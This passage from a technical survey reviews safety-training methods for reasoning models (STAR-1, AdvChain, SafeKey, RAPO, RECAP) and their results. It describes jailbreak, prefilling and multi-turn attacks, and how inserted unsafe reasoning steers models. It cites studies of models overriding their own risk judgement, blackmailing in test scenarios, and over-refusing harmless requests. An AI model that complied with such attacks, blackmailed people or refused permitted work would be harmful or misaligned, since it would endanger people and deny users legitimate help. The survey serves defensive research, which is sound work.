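| Qwen-32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety rises by an average of 40 points and reasoning falls by 1.1, a much better trade-off than in *Safety Tax*. This may be partly because the safety traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which had also been used to teach all five models to reason. The loss in reasoning was much larger when Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a different model, s1.1-7B, on STAR-1 at five times the learning rate. The model's average reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%.

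Xie and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar wording causes the drop in accuracy, so they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. This raised accuracy after training on DirectRefusal from 18.5% to 48.7%. With STAR-1 it recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost, so wording can't be the whole cause.

Training the distilled Qwen-7B on 1,000 random SafeChain examples produced 67.1% safe responses, and training it on all 40,000 produced 70.6%, compared with 93.3% for STAR-1. Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's higher score to its policy-based reasoning and strict scoring. A direct comparison supports the role of scoring, since 1,000 lower-scoring examples made by the same procedure reached only 83.9%. The evidence for the policies is weaker because STAR-1 also had a stronger teacher than SafeChain, and all of its examples are harmful requests, while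 fewer than half of SafeChain's are.

Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and trained on the answers alone. The share of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% in the smallest reasoning model and from 94.6% to 89.5% in the Llama model. Three ordinary chat models were slightly safer when trained without traces than with them. If deliberation itself made models safer, the chat models should have benefited from the traces too. A simpler explanation is that a reasoning model keeps writing traces after safety training, and needs examples of what a trace should look like when the request is harmful.

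Safety traces don't have to be long to make attacks less successful. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained the distilled Qwen-7B on several kinds of trace and attacked it in three ways. Attacks succeeded 63.3% of the time before training, and just as often after training on refusals with an empty trace. The rate fell to 6.7% with carefully prompted long traces, 7.3% with short ones, and 4.0% with a template that checks the request against eight fixed categories. The short traces and the template caused more over-refusal (12.0% and 10.7%) than the long traces (6.7%).

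A model also doesn't need many examples. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on just ten from STAR-1, and its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, almost the same as with all 1,000. The ten examples may have taught the model to start refusals it already knew how to write, since so few can hardly teach it eight policies. The side effects fit this explanation. On XSTest, the set of harmless but alarming requests, the model's score for helping fell from 100% to 30.2% after training on ten examples and to 49.2% after training on 1,000, and the model relied heavily on stock phrases.

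Wang and colleagues noticed over-refusal in their models and tried to reduce it with harmless examples. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 1,000 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure, so a request about breaking into a house might become one about securing it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces and answers for the new requests, and 915 of them passed a check for safety, sound reasoning and willingness to help. Adding these to STAR-1 raised the average helpfulness score of two models on XSTest from 68.9% to 78.1%, with a partial refusal counted as half. Safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and the models still refused many harmless requests.

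### One trace from each dataset

Huang and colleagues give a SafeChain example in which the user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. Wang and colleagues give a STAR-1 example in which the user wants to find witnesses to threaten them. Numbering the sentences in each example shows where the safety judgements appear.

| | SafeChain trace | STAR-1 trace |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 sentences | 12 sentences |
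| First remark that the request is serious | Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 |
| First decision not to help | Sentence 6 | Sentence 8 |
| Main reasons from law, policy or harm | Sentences 7, 10, 11, 13, 17 and 18 | Sentences 5 to 7 |
| Decision repeated | Sentences 15 and 19 | Sentences 10 to 12 |

The SafeChain trace contains about ten safety judgements and the STAR-1 trace about eight, depending on what counts as one. They are spread throughout each trace, but no later judgement changes an earlier one. In the SafeChain trace, the decision to refuse comes before most of the reasons for it. In the STAR-1 trace, the rule comes before the decision, so a student model that learned this order could let the rule influence the outcome. The STAR-1 trace also cites "Section 1" of a policy that the student never sees.

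Two examples can't represent 41,000, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report where in the traces safety judgements occur across their datasets. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *AdvChain*, where they had a language model rate the safety of every step in STAR-1 traces. The ratings stayed safe throughout.

### Traces that contain an error

A dataset of faultless reasoning traces can teach a model how to begin safely, but it contains no examples of recovering from unsafe reasoning. *Self-ReSET* objects that reasoning models will inevitably enter unsafe states, which this training never shows them.

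Zhu, Wu and colleagues argue that small errors in a reasoning trace grow as the trace continues, which they call the snowball effect. They collected traces that began safely but ended in a harmful answer, using the distilled Qwen-7B with and without STAR-1 training. GPT-4o rated each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The average rating started below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. When the models ended up refusing harmless requests, the first steps were helpful but later ones expressed growing doubt.

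The rise itself proves little, because the researchers selected traces that started safe and ended harmful, so the average had to rise. It also appeared without STAR-1 training, so the training can't be the cause. The analysis does show that some traces still start safe and become harmful after STAR-1 training.

AdvChain training uses 1,000 traces in which the reasoning goes wrong and recovers. Of these, 800 answer harmful requests from STAR-1. A teacher model takes the original trace, with steps c₁ to cₙ, and inserts two passages after step k:

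new trace = c₁ … c_k, temptation, correction, c_{k+1} … cₙ

For the burglary request, the temptation might be to assume that the user is a locksmith and start comparing locks. The correction would then be to notice that nothing in the request supports this and return to refusing. The other 200 traces answer harmless requests. For the user locked out of their own house, the inserted temptation would be to suspect a burglary and lean towards refusing, and the correction would be to recognise a false alarm.

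Unlike Qi's training on recovery examples, AdvChain trains the model on the whole trace, including the error. The model therefore also learns to write temptations. *STAR-S* (2026) leaves flawed reasoning out of the training loss for this reason.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues tested recovery using 150 traces in which the distilled Qwen-7B had correctly refused. A teacher inserted a shift towards compliance into each trace, and each model had to continue from there. The table gives the distilled Qwen-7B's harmful compliance in this test and two others, and its over-refusal on XSTest.

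| Training | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After an inserted unsafe turn | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 45.4% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| SafeChain | 38.0% | 39.7% | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 28.1% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.0% |

The STAR-1 row best supports the objection. That model refused nearly all direct requests, but it recovered less than half the time once its reasoning trace had turned unsafe. With AdvChain training, it recovered about nine times in ten, and its math and coding scores stayed within 2 points of the original model's.

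The gap was smaller on Qwen3-4B. After an inserted turn, harmful compliance was 12.7% with STAR-1 and 8.7% with AdvChain, a difference of six prompts out of 150. With this model, STAR-1 did slightly better than AdvChain on direct requests.

Several differences besides the corrections could have helped AdvChain. Its learning rate was ten times the STAR-1 default over about the same number of updates, so training changed the model more. Its low over-refusal may come simply from including 200 harmless requests in the data, since the STAR-1 comparison had none. Adding 200 of STAR-1's own harmless examples to that comparison would have tested this. The over-refusal figures also depend on how the model is trained and how refusals are detected. Lee and colleagues, who trained only a small set of added weights and used a classifier instead of a keyword search, measured 2.4% for the same model after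 STAR-1 training.

Training on traces that waver can make a model less safe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found many traces from DeepSeek-R1 that rejected the harmful part of a jailbreak but hesitated over its framing, such as whether to play the requested character. Removing every other kind of flawed trace from the training data did not make the student model safer. When they also removed the hesitant traces, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45% to 21%. AdvChain's temptations go further than this hesitation, but an explicit correction always follows, which may be why they don't cause the same harm.

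The recovery test also closely resembles the training, because in both a teacher model inserts an unsafe passage into an otherwise safe trace. According to *Self-ReSET*, such fixed examples differ substantially from the errors a model makes in its own reasoning, so fine-tuning on them teaches recovery less well than reinforcement learning does.

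## Strengthening the sentence that raises a safety concern: SafeKey

After STAR-1 training, reasoning models refuse most direct harmful requests but still answer many jailbreak prompts. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces these failures to one sentence near the start of the reasoning trace and presents a training method to strengthen it.

### The sentence after the restatement

Reasoning models usually begin a trace by restating the request. For the burglary request, a trace might start, "The user wants to know how to break into a house." Zhou and colleagues call the next sentence the key sentence, because it usually shows whether the rest of the response will be safe. A model that writes something like "Hmm, this is concerning" tends to refuse, while one that writes "First, I need to think about how door locks work" tends to give the instructions.

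To see how common this pattern is, the SafeKey paper examines 30 responses to harmful requests from each of two models, the 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and a copy of it trained on STAR-1. All 60 responses began with a restatement. The next sentence indicated the outcome in 26 of the original model's responses and in all 30 of the trained model's.

The trained model's result is weak evidence because the model gave harmful responses to only about 3% of requests in this test set. Nearly all 30 responses must therefore have been refusals, and any cautious sentence would have matched the outcome. The original model gave harmful responses to about a third of requests, so its 26 out of 30 is more informative. Some of its traces raised a safety concern at the beginning and still ended in an answer. Zhou and colleagues also didn't swap one key sentence for another and regenerate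 the rest, as Yamaguchi and colleagues had done with opening sentences, so the count shows that the key sentence predicts the outcome but not that it causes it.

The researchers also observed that a jailbreak prompt may hide a harmful request inside a long story, but the model's restatement often leaves most of the story out. They collected 148 restatements from successful attacks on the STAR-1-trained model, then asked the same model to judge from each restatement alone whether the request was safe. It recognised the harm in 80.4% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 59.9%. They conclude that the model had often written down the information it needed to refuse the request but failed to use it.

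All 148 restatements came from harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. STAR-1 training makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests too, which may explain part of the trained model's lead over GPT-4o. The test also asked directly about safety, which may have helped as much as the shorter text did.

### Two additions to ordinary fine-tuning

SafeKey uses the 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless examples from STAR-1. GPT-4o marked where the restatement ends in each trace, and the researchers checked the harder cases by hand. Each example then has a request X, a restatement U and a key sentence K.

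The first addition is a pair of small classifiers that predict from the model's last-layer activations whether the request is safe:

S₁ = H₁(average activation over X and U)

S₂ = H₂(average activation over U)

classifier loss = −½ Σᵢ [y log Sᵢ + (1 − y) log(1 − Sᵢ)]

Here y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and each H is a single linear layer. The probes in earlier sections only read activations, but this loss also changes the model that produces them. Training pushes the activations for harmful and harmless requests apart, and the model writes the key sentence from those activations. SafeKey discards the classifiers after training.

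H₂ covers only the restatement because an unfamiliar jailbreak may look harmless even when the model's summary of it does not. However, H₂ can still contain information from the request, X, because every token in the restatement depends on it.

The second addition does hide the request. The model has to predict the key sentence from the restatement alone:

masked loss = −Σₜ log P(kₜ | mask, U, earlier tokens of K)

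Suppose a user asks, inside a story about a dystopia, how to use someone else's credit card unnoticed. When the story is hidden, the model has to produce the key sentence, "isn't this illegal?", from its restatement of the request, "they want to use a card that isn't theirs". This should strengthen the link between the restatement and the key sentence, which seemed weak in the 148 failures.

The complete loss is

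total loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + 0.2 · classifier loss + 0.2 · masked loss

The two additions start only after 60% of training, because using them earlier made the model worse at learning the example traces.

### Most of the gain comes before the key sentence

Zhou and colleagues tested each addition separately on distilled models of three sizes. The table gives the average share of harmful responses across six sets of harmful requests and attacks.

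| Model | STAR-1 data only | With classifiers | With masked prediction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6% | 18.5% | 24.8% | 17.8% |
| 8B | 23.2% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 16.3% |
| 14B | 17.6% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 11.1% |

The classifiers alone achieve more than 90% of the full reduction in every model, although their loss acts only on the text before the key sentence. In a further control, the researchers gave the key sentence extra weight in ordinary fine-tuning, with the request visible, and safety barely improved. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a clearer internal representation of harm before the model reaches the key sentence.

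Another variant applied one of the classifiers to the whole response. It was the least safe version that Zhou and colleagues compared, and they infer that early safety signals matter more than late ones. The training traces could also explain the result. For harmful requests, they state that the model must refuse, so a classifier that sees the whole trace can get the label from those words, and training then puts little pressure on the model to change its earlier activations. The result therefore doesn't show that a check later in the trace would be useless.

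The SafeKey paper also reports that the classifiers barely learned when their training could not change the model, and takes this as evidence that SafeKey creates stronger safety signals. But the classifiers train for only about 30 updates. At the model's learning rate of 0.00001, a linear layer would hardly change in so few updates, even if the activations already contained the answer.

### Results and over-refusal

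The next table compares the distilled models before safety training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the STAR-1 data, and after SafeKey. The multi-turn attacks build up to a harmful request over a conversation. The prefilling attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful response. A higher XSTest score means less over-refusal.

| Model and training | Average harmful | Jailbreaks | Multi-turn attacks | Prefilling | XSTest score |
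|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 51.9% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.1% | 94.4 |
| 7B, STAR-1 data | 25.6% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 29.8% | 77.2 |
| 7B, SafeKey | 17.8% | 22.4% | 37.8% | 16.5% | 70.4 |
| 8B, none | 49.5% | 72.8% | 42.7% | 70.2% | 96.8 |
| 8B, STAR-1 data | 23.2% | 27.6% | 48.3% | 24.0% | 82.6 |
| 8B, SafeKey | 16.3% | 18.0% | 39.9% | 12.4% | 78.2 |
| 14B, none | 36.9% | 56.4% | 37.1% | 48.8% | 97.4 |
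| 14B, STAR-1 data | 17.6% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 87.4 |
| 14B, SafeKey | 11.1% | 10.8% | 30.8% | 7.4% | 83.2 |

SafeKey lowered the average for all three models, by about 7 points more than training on the STAR-1 data alone did. The 9.6-point figure in the paper's abstract matches the average over the four harder test sets. Scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed close to those of the original models.

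GPT-4o judged each trace and answer together, and these figures count only the responses it gave the worst of five harm scores. Under the scoring rules, a response that contained explicitly prohibited content but didn't directly fulfil the request would get the second-worst score, so it wouldn't be counted.

SafeKey improved results on harmful requests but increased over-refusal. The 7B model's XSTest score fell by 6.8 points, on top of the drop from STAR-1 training. A lower threshold for suspicion could explain both changes, since a more suspicious model would refuse many disguised harmful requests and a smaller number of harmless ones. A random increase in refusals can't explain them, because harmful responses fell by 30% and the XSTest score by only 9% of its value. Zhou and colleagues accept the over-refusal because they consider borderline requests rare in real use, but they give no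 usage data.

### One early re-check

SafeKey strengthens a single safety judgement near the start of the trace. Neither of its additions trains the model to judge safety again later, and the STAR-1 traces contain few examples of recovering from a bad key sentence.

The prefilling test doesn't measure such recovery. Twenty tokens is about one sentence, so the supplied text would usually end during or just after the restatement, and the model would still write its own key sentence. A harder test would supply the restatement, a key sentence that starts the task, and a few sentences of burglary advice. If the SafeKey model still refused much more often than the STAR-1 model, SafeKey's training would have affected more than the opening.

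Two printed traces for the credit-card request suggest that the outcome may be settled even before the key sentence. The SafeKey model's trace starts with how to respond to "this user's query", then turns to whether the matter is illegal, cites a policy and ends in a refusal. The trace from the model trained only on STAR-1 data starts with how someone might use another person's card and ends in advice on avoiding detection. Their first sentences already differ in the same way as the openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues found to be decisive, so the key sentence may have followed from the opening.

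In the trace that ended in advice, the model also notes that using someone else's card is illegal, then reasons that the rules might differ in a hypothetical world. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that in nearly 80% of unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, the model had similarly identified the risk and then overridden its own judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. In more than half of the cases where the model overrode its judgement, it decided that adding a warning would be enough.

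A key sentence that only expresses concern can therefore precede a harmful answer. SafeKey may reduce such cases by strengthening the concern, but a model trained to detect harm early still needs a way to maintain that judgement in the paragraphs that follow.

### The argument that one sentence is too little

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) that a one-sentence judgement is unreliable against complex attacks, and that a model should write more safety analysis for more complex prompts.

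Wei and colleagues treat the trace as a set of examples from which the model learns as it writes. Language models can pick up a task from examples in their context, and in simplified models this works like a step of ordinary training. They treat a sentence such as "making a bomb is harmful" as one such example, made up of a concept and a verdict on it.

They represent a jailbreak prompt as the average of one harmful concept c₀ and k unrelated harmless ones that disguise it:

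x₀ = (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_k) / (k + 1)

The model gives the harmful concept on its own a safety score of δ, which is just enough for a refusal, and gives the harmless concepts a score of 0. The whole prompt then scores only δ/(k + 1), so the disguise dilutes the signal. If the trace contains t statements that c₀ is harmful, each with strength η, the score rises to

score = [δ + ηt(1 − δ)] / (k + 1)

The model refuses once this reaches δ, which requires

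t ≥ δk / [η(1 − δ)]

The amount of safety reasoning required grows in proportion to the complexity of the prompt. With δ and η both at 0.5, for instance, a prompt with one disguising concept needs two safety statements, and a prompt with three needs six.

We can learn little about re-checking from the derivation, because all t statements make the same point, so writing "this is harmful" six times would work as well as six separate judgements. The derivation also assumes that the model bases its final decision on the whole disguised prompt. If the model relied instead on a restatement in which the harmful concept stood alone, the score would immediately be δ, and no further statements would be needed. SafeKey's masked objective is meant to make the model do roughly this, so the theorem excludes the case that SafeKey relies on.

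Wei and colleagues also measured how much of a trace deals with safety, using Qwen3-1.7B and a test set with three levels of attack complexity.

| Attack complexity | Average thinking tokens | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when the attack worked | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| Level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

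Refusals contained a larger share of safety text at every level, but this could be a result of refusing. The researchers counted any sentence with a word such as "harm", "illegal", "cannot" or "avoid" as safety reasoning, and a model about to refuse naturally uses such words. The shares fell partly because the traces got longer. If refusals were about as long as the average trace, they contained roughly 200 tokens of safety text at level 1 and 270 at level 3, so the amount of safety reasoning may have risen with complexity.

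### How RAPO rewards safety analysis

RAPO begins with fine-tuning on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained writes a paragraph of safety analysis. Its instructions call for two or three sentences for a direct request, four to six for an indirect one, and at least eight for a complex one. The model then continues from this paragraph to a full reasoning trace and answer. Harmless prompts get an analysis too, so that the model doesn't learn to write one only when a request already looks harmful.

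In the reinforcement learning stage, training compares the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. The original model acts as judge. It scores the safety paragraph from −1 to 1 and the answer as −1 or 1, and the reward is the sum. For a harmful prompt, the possible totals are:

| Safety paragraph | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the complexity of the prompt | 2 | 0 |
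| Too short or too long | 1 | −1 |
| Contains other material or is incoherent | 0 | −2 |

The judge's instructions define a suitable analysis largely by its number of sentences: two to four for a direct request, five to eight for an indirect one, and more than eight for a complex one. They also tie a prompt's complexity to its length, so even a harmless question requires a long safety analysis if it runs to several paragraphs. The "risk-aware" reward therefore mostly rewards matching the length of the analysis to the length and difficulty of the prompt.

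A suitable safety paragraph earns an extra point whether or not the model refuses. When every response in a group refuses, their scores differ only by this point, so training adjusts the safety text even though the outcomes are the same.

### What the longer analysis adds

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and a small distilled DeepSeek model. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on the WildJailbreak test and how often they answered harmless requests on XSTest.

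| Model | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: STAR-1 | Jailbreaks: RAPO | XSTest: before | XSTest: STAR-1 | XSTest: RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 21.3% | 7.4% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 21.8% | 15.8% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 68.7% | 49.4% | 5.6% | 96.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |

RAPO reduced jailbreak success sharply and caused less over-refusal than STAR-1 in the two smaller models. General knowledge scores fell by 1 to 3 points. The comparison favours RAPO somewhat, because the STAR-1 models were trained only on harmful requests, while RAPO's data included harmless ones. RAPO's training also used 300 prompts from the project that produced the WildJailbreak test. In a separate test, PAIR attacks succeeded 17% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B trained with RAPO, compared with 23% for STAR-1 and 14% for another method that trains models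 to infer the user's intent.

The automatic judge adds some uncertainty to RAPO's results. The tests used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark on the trace and answer together. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared HarmBench's evaluator with human labels on 100 responses. The evaluator matched the human labels for 87% of the answers but only 63% of the traces.

A test of RAPO's parts on Qwen3-1.7B bears most directly on whether more safety analysis helps.

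| Training | Harmful compliance on jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1% |
| With reward for the safety paragraph only | 34.4% |
| With reward for the answer only | 22.3% |
| With both rewards | 15.8% |

Rewarding only the safety paragraph hardly improved on fine-tuning. Most of the later gain came from rewarding the answer, and rewarding both took off another 6.5 points. A longer analysis therefore seems to help when training also makes the model act on it.

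The judge's verdicts fit poorly with the claim that the analysis must grow with the prompt. In the last round of training, the judge still rated 76% of Qwen3-1.7B's safety paragraphs as relevant but too slight, even though that model's harmful compliance had fallen by more than three quarters. It rated 78% of the DeepSeek model's paragraphs as suitable. The judge for each model was that model's original version, so the two percentages may reflect different standards.

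RAPO's analysis is longer than SafeKey's key sentence, but it comes at the start of the trace. Wei and colleagues put it there partly because a separate paragraph is easier to score, and partly because a model that addresses safety late may already have written something harmful in its trace. They don't report a test that cuts the paragraph off after its first sentence and lets the model continue, which would show whether the other sentences affect the decision. Other groups' retests have been less favourable to both methods. When Ri and colleagues trained four reasoning models with SafeKey and with RAPO, neither method lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of them.

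## Training recovery from unsafe reasoning: RECAP and Self-ReSET

SafeKey and RAPO both put their safety judgement near the start of the trace, and neither trains the model to recover when that judgement is wrong. RECAP starts the model partway through a flawed trace and rewards it for reaching a good answer. Peng and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the method in October 2025 and revised their paper in August 2026. *Self-ReSET* (May 2026) applies the same idea to the model's own mistakes.

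### Continuing another model's reasoning

Peng and colleagues first tested how easily one model's reasoning can steer another. They took five distilled DeepSeek models and had each write traces for the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The least safe of the five was Qwen-1.5B and the safest was Qwen-32B. The researchers cut the traces of these two models after 200 words and had the others continue from there. GPT-4o judged only the final answers. Four of the models gave these shares of safe answers:

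| Model that continues | No supplied opening | Opening from Qwen-1.5B | Opening from Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |

The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 36.4% after the unsafe openings and rose by an average of 91.7% after the safer ones. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is high mostly because the smallest model's score more than tripled. Qwen-14B gained less than 2 points from the safer openings.

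Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-32B scored about the same as usual when they continued from their own openings, so the content of the opening mattered rather than the mere fact of supplying one. Qwen3-4B, a newer model from another training line, had been safer than both of the models whose reasoning it continued, but it became less safe with either set of openings, by 19.5% and 11.4%.

The test shows that models tend to go along with reasoning they are given. The same happened in mathematics, where reasoning from Qwen-1.5B lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy from 89.8% to 82.8%. But the test doesn't show that the first sentence determines whether a model refuses, because these openings are long. After safety training, Qwen-14B's complete traces for the same requests averaged 222 to 262 tokens, or roughly 200 words at most, so a 200-word opening from a safe model may already contain its decision to refuse.

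Models can follow a bad line of thought even when they can recognise it as bad. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave distilled DeepSeek models thoughts about an entirely different question. The models classified most of these as unhelpful, but often carried on with the wrong question when the researchers placed the same thoughts in the models' own traces. Larger models recovered less well than smaller ones from short irrelevant thoughts. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably after an incorrect solution but only a little after an irrelevant one.

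Supplied reasoning also steers a model on harmless tasks. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid containing walls, a key and a locked door. When they transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's next move tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing the model's activations gave them much less control over the move.

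Inserting text into a model's reasoning can also make it safer. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, monitored the traces of models that reason about images and text, and inserted "Wait, think safely" whenever a trace scored as unsafe. For one model, this cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 63.3% to 5.7%, and a correction in the first three reasoning steps was usually enough. The method involved no training, so these models could already recover but needed a prompt to do so.

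Single sentences inserted from outside have weaker effects. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, which they wrote themselves or took from other traces, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. The inserted sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them. The researchers then regenerated the trace at the same point until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning on its own. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

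*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) similarly reports that models often still reached the right answer after someone tampered with their reasoning, although random text commonly made the rest of the trace more than 50% longer. Models recover less easily from a 200-word opening than from a stray sentence, because there is no earlier reasoning that contradicts the opening.

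### How RECAP trains a model to recover

RECAP stands for "Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling". "Counter-aligned" means the supplied opening leads away from the right answer. It starts to plan a harmful answer when the request is harmful and leans towards refusing when the request is harmless.

The unsafe openings come from the distilled Qwen-7B, which has had little safety training. It writes five traces for each harmful request, and the researchers keep one that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. If none qualifies, they take the one least likely to be safe. The over-cautious openings come from the same model after fine-tuning on STAR-1's harmful requests alone, which often makes its reasoning about harmless requests end in refusal too. Each opening is 500 words long.

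The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the harmful and harmless requests get an opening, and none of the mathematics problems do. For the burglary request, the model might have to continue from a trace that already compares window locks. For the user locked out of their own house, it might have to continue from a paragraph about why such advice is too dangerous to give.

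The model writes 16 continuations of each prompt, and each continuation receives a reward R based only on the request and the final answer. A safety classifier scores answers to harmful requests. Another language model scores answers to harmless ones, with 1 for helping, 0.5 for an unclear response and 0 for a refusal. Training then compares the 16 rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

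objective = average of Aᵢ · P_new(token t) / P_old(token t)

Here P_old is the probability the model gave a token when it wrote the continuation, and P_new is the probability it gives that token now. The average covers every token the model wrote after the opening, in all 16 continuations. Training raises the probability of tokens in continuations that scored above the group's mean and lowers it for tokens in those that scored below. A limit on the ratio stops a single update from changing any token's probability too much.

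Suppose 4 of 16 continuations of the burglary trace are refusals, with a reward of 1, and the other 12 give instructions, with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each refusal and −0.58 for each set of instructions. Each recovery gets more weight than each failure because recoveries are rarer.

RECAP excludes the supplied words from the training objective, as in Qi's recovery examples. Unlike AdvChain, which trained models to imitate corrected errors, RECAP never shows the model an example correction, so the model has to find a recovery through sampling.

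Training drops prompts on which all 16 continuations score well, or all score zero, because there is no difference between them to learn from. A model soon learns to refuse direct harmful requests almost every time, so those prompts stop contributing to training. Adding an unsafe opening makes the outcome uncertain again, which may explain much of RECAP's effect. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) deliberately uses this approach in mathematics. One version of its method starts the model partway through a failed attempt, at a point from which it still succeeds about half the time, and the trained model recovers better from misleading early steps.

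RECAP thereby also reaches the text after a bad opening, which Qi and colleagues had found missing from older safety training.

### RECAP against plain reinforcement learning

The most informative comparison is with a model trained on the same 5,000 prompts and rewards but without any openings. Peng and colleagues ran this comparison on two distilled models, using test openings from Qwen-1.5B. Fortress is a set of 500 expert-written attacks about national security and public safety, with a harmless counterpart.

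| Test | Llama-8B, untrained | Plain RL | RECAP | Qwen-14B, untrained | Plain RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Safe after an unsafe opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Safe on WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Safe on Fortress | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
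| Helpful on XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Helpful on harmless Fortress | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning did nearly as well as RECAP on direct requests, but much worse when the reasoning trace began unsafely. In that case, the Llama model gave a harmful answer about 21% of the time after plain reinforcement learning, about 1% after RECAP, and about 41% after fine-tuning on STAR-1.

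The training openings came from Qwen-7B and the test openings from Qwen-1.5B. Peng and colleagues point out that these are different models, but both learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so their reasoning traces are probably similar. The jailbreak results are better evidence that the training generalises, since those tests supplied no opening. Human annotators reviewed 250 responses and rated 92.8% of RECAP's answers as safe, compared with 82.0% for plain reinforcement learning.

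The improvement in over-refusal varied more. The Llama model's XSTest score was 13.9 points higher with RECAP than with plain reinforcement learning, but only 6 points higher when the safety reward was a yes or no. Qwen-14B didn't improve on XSTest. RECAP made neither model less helpful than it had been before training, while STAR-1 made at least one of them less helpful. Mathematics scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

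Peng and colleagues also offer a theorem. After T training steps, it bounds RECAP's advantage in expected reward from below:

advantage ≥ β · Σ (g − e − z) − small terms

The sum runs over the training steps. β is the weight that the evaluation gives to cases with a bad opening, g is RECAP's improvement on such cases in one step, e is the error in its updates, and z is how much plain reinforcement learning improves on those cases by accident. The bound is positive only if g exceeds e + z, so it nearly assumes that the method works. Plain reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's safety after an unsafe opening from 45.1% to 79.2%, which contradicts the paper's argument that z is usually near zero because plain reinforcement learning never includes bad openings.

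### Which openings help

Peng and colleagues varied the openings on the Llama model, using the 2,000 harmful and harmless requests but not the mathematics. In these runs, only harmful requests had openings.

| Harmful requests with an unsafe opening | Safe after an unsafe opening | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
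| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| All | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

A share of 75% gave the best protection against jailbreaks. The researchers chose 50% because it offered the best balance with helpfulness.

The last row shows that recovering from an unsafe opening and starting safely are separate skills. When every harmful request had an unsafe opening, the model recovered best but resisted jailbreaks less well than when 75% did. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because it had no practice in starting a safe trace by itself.

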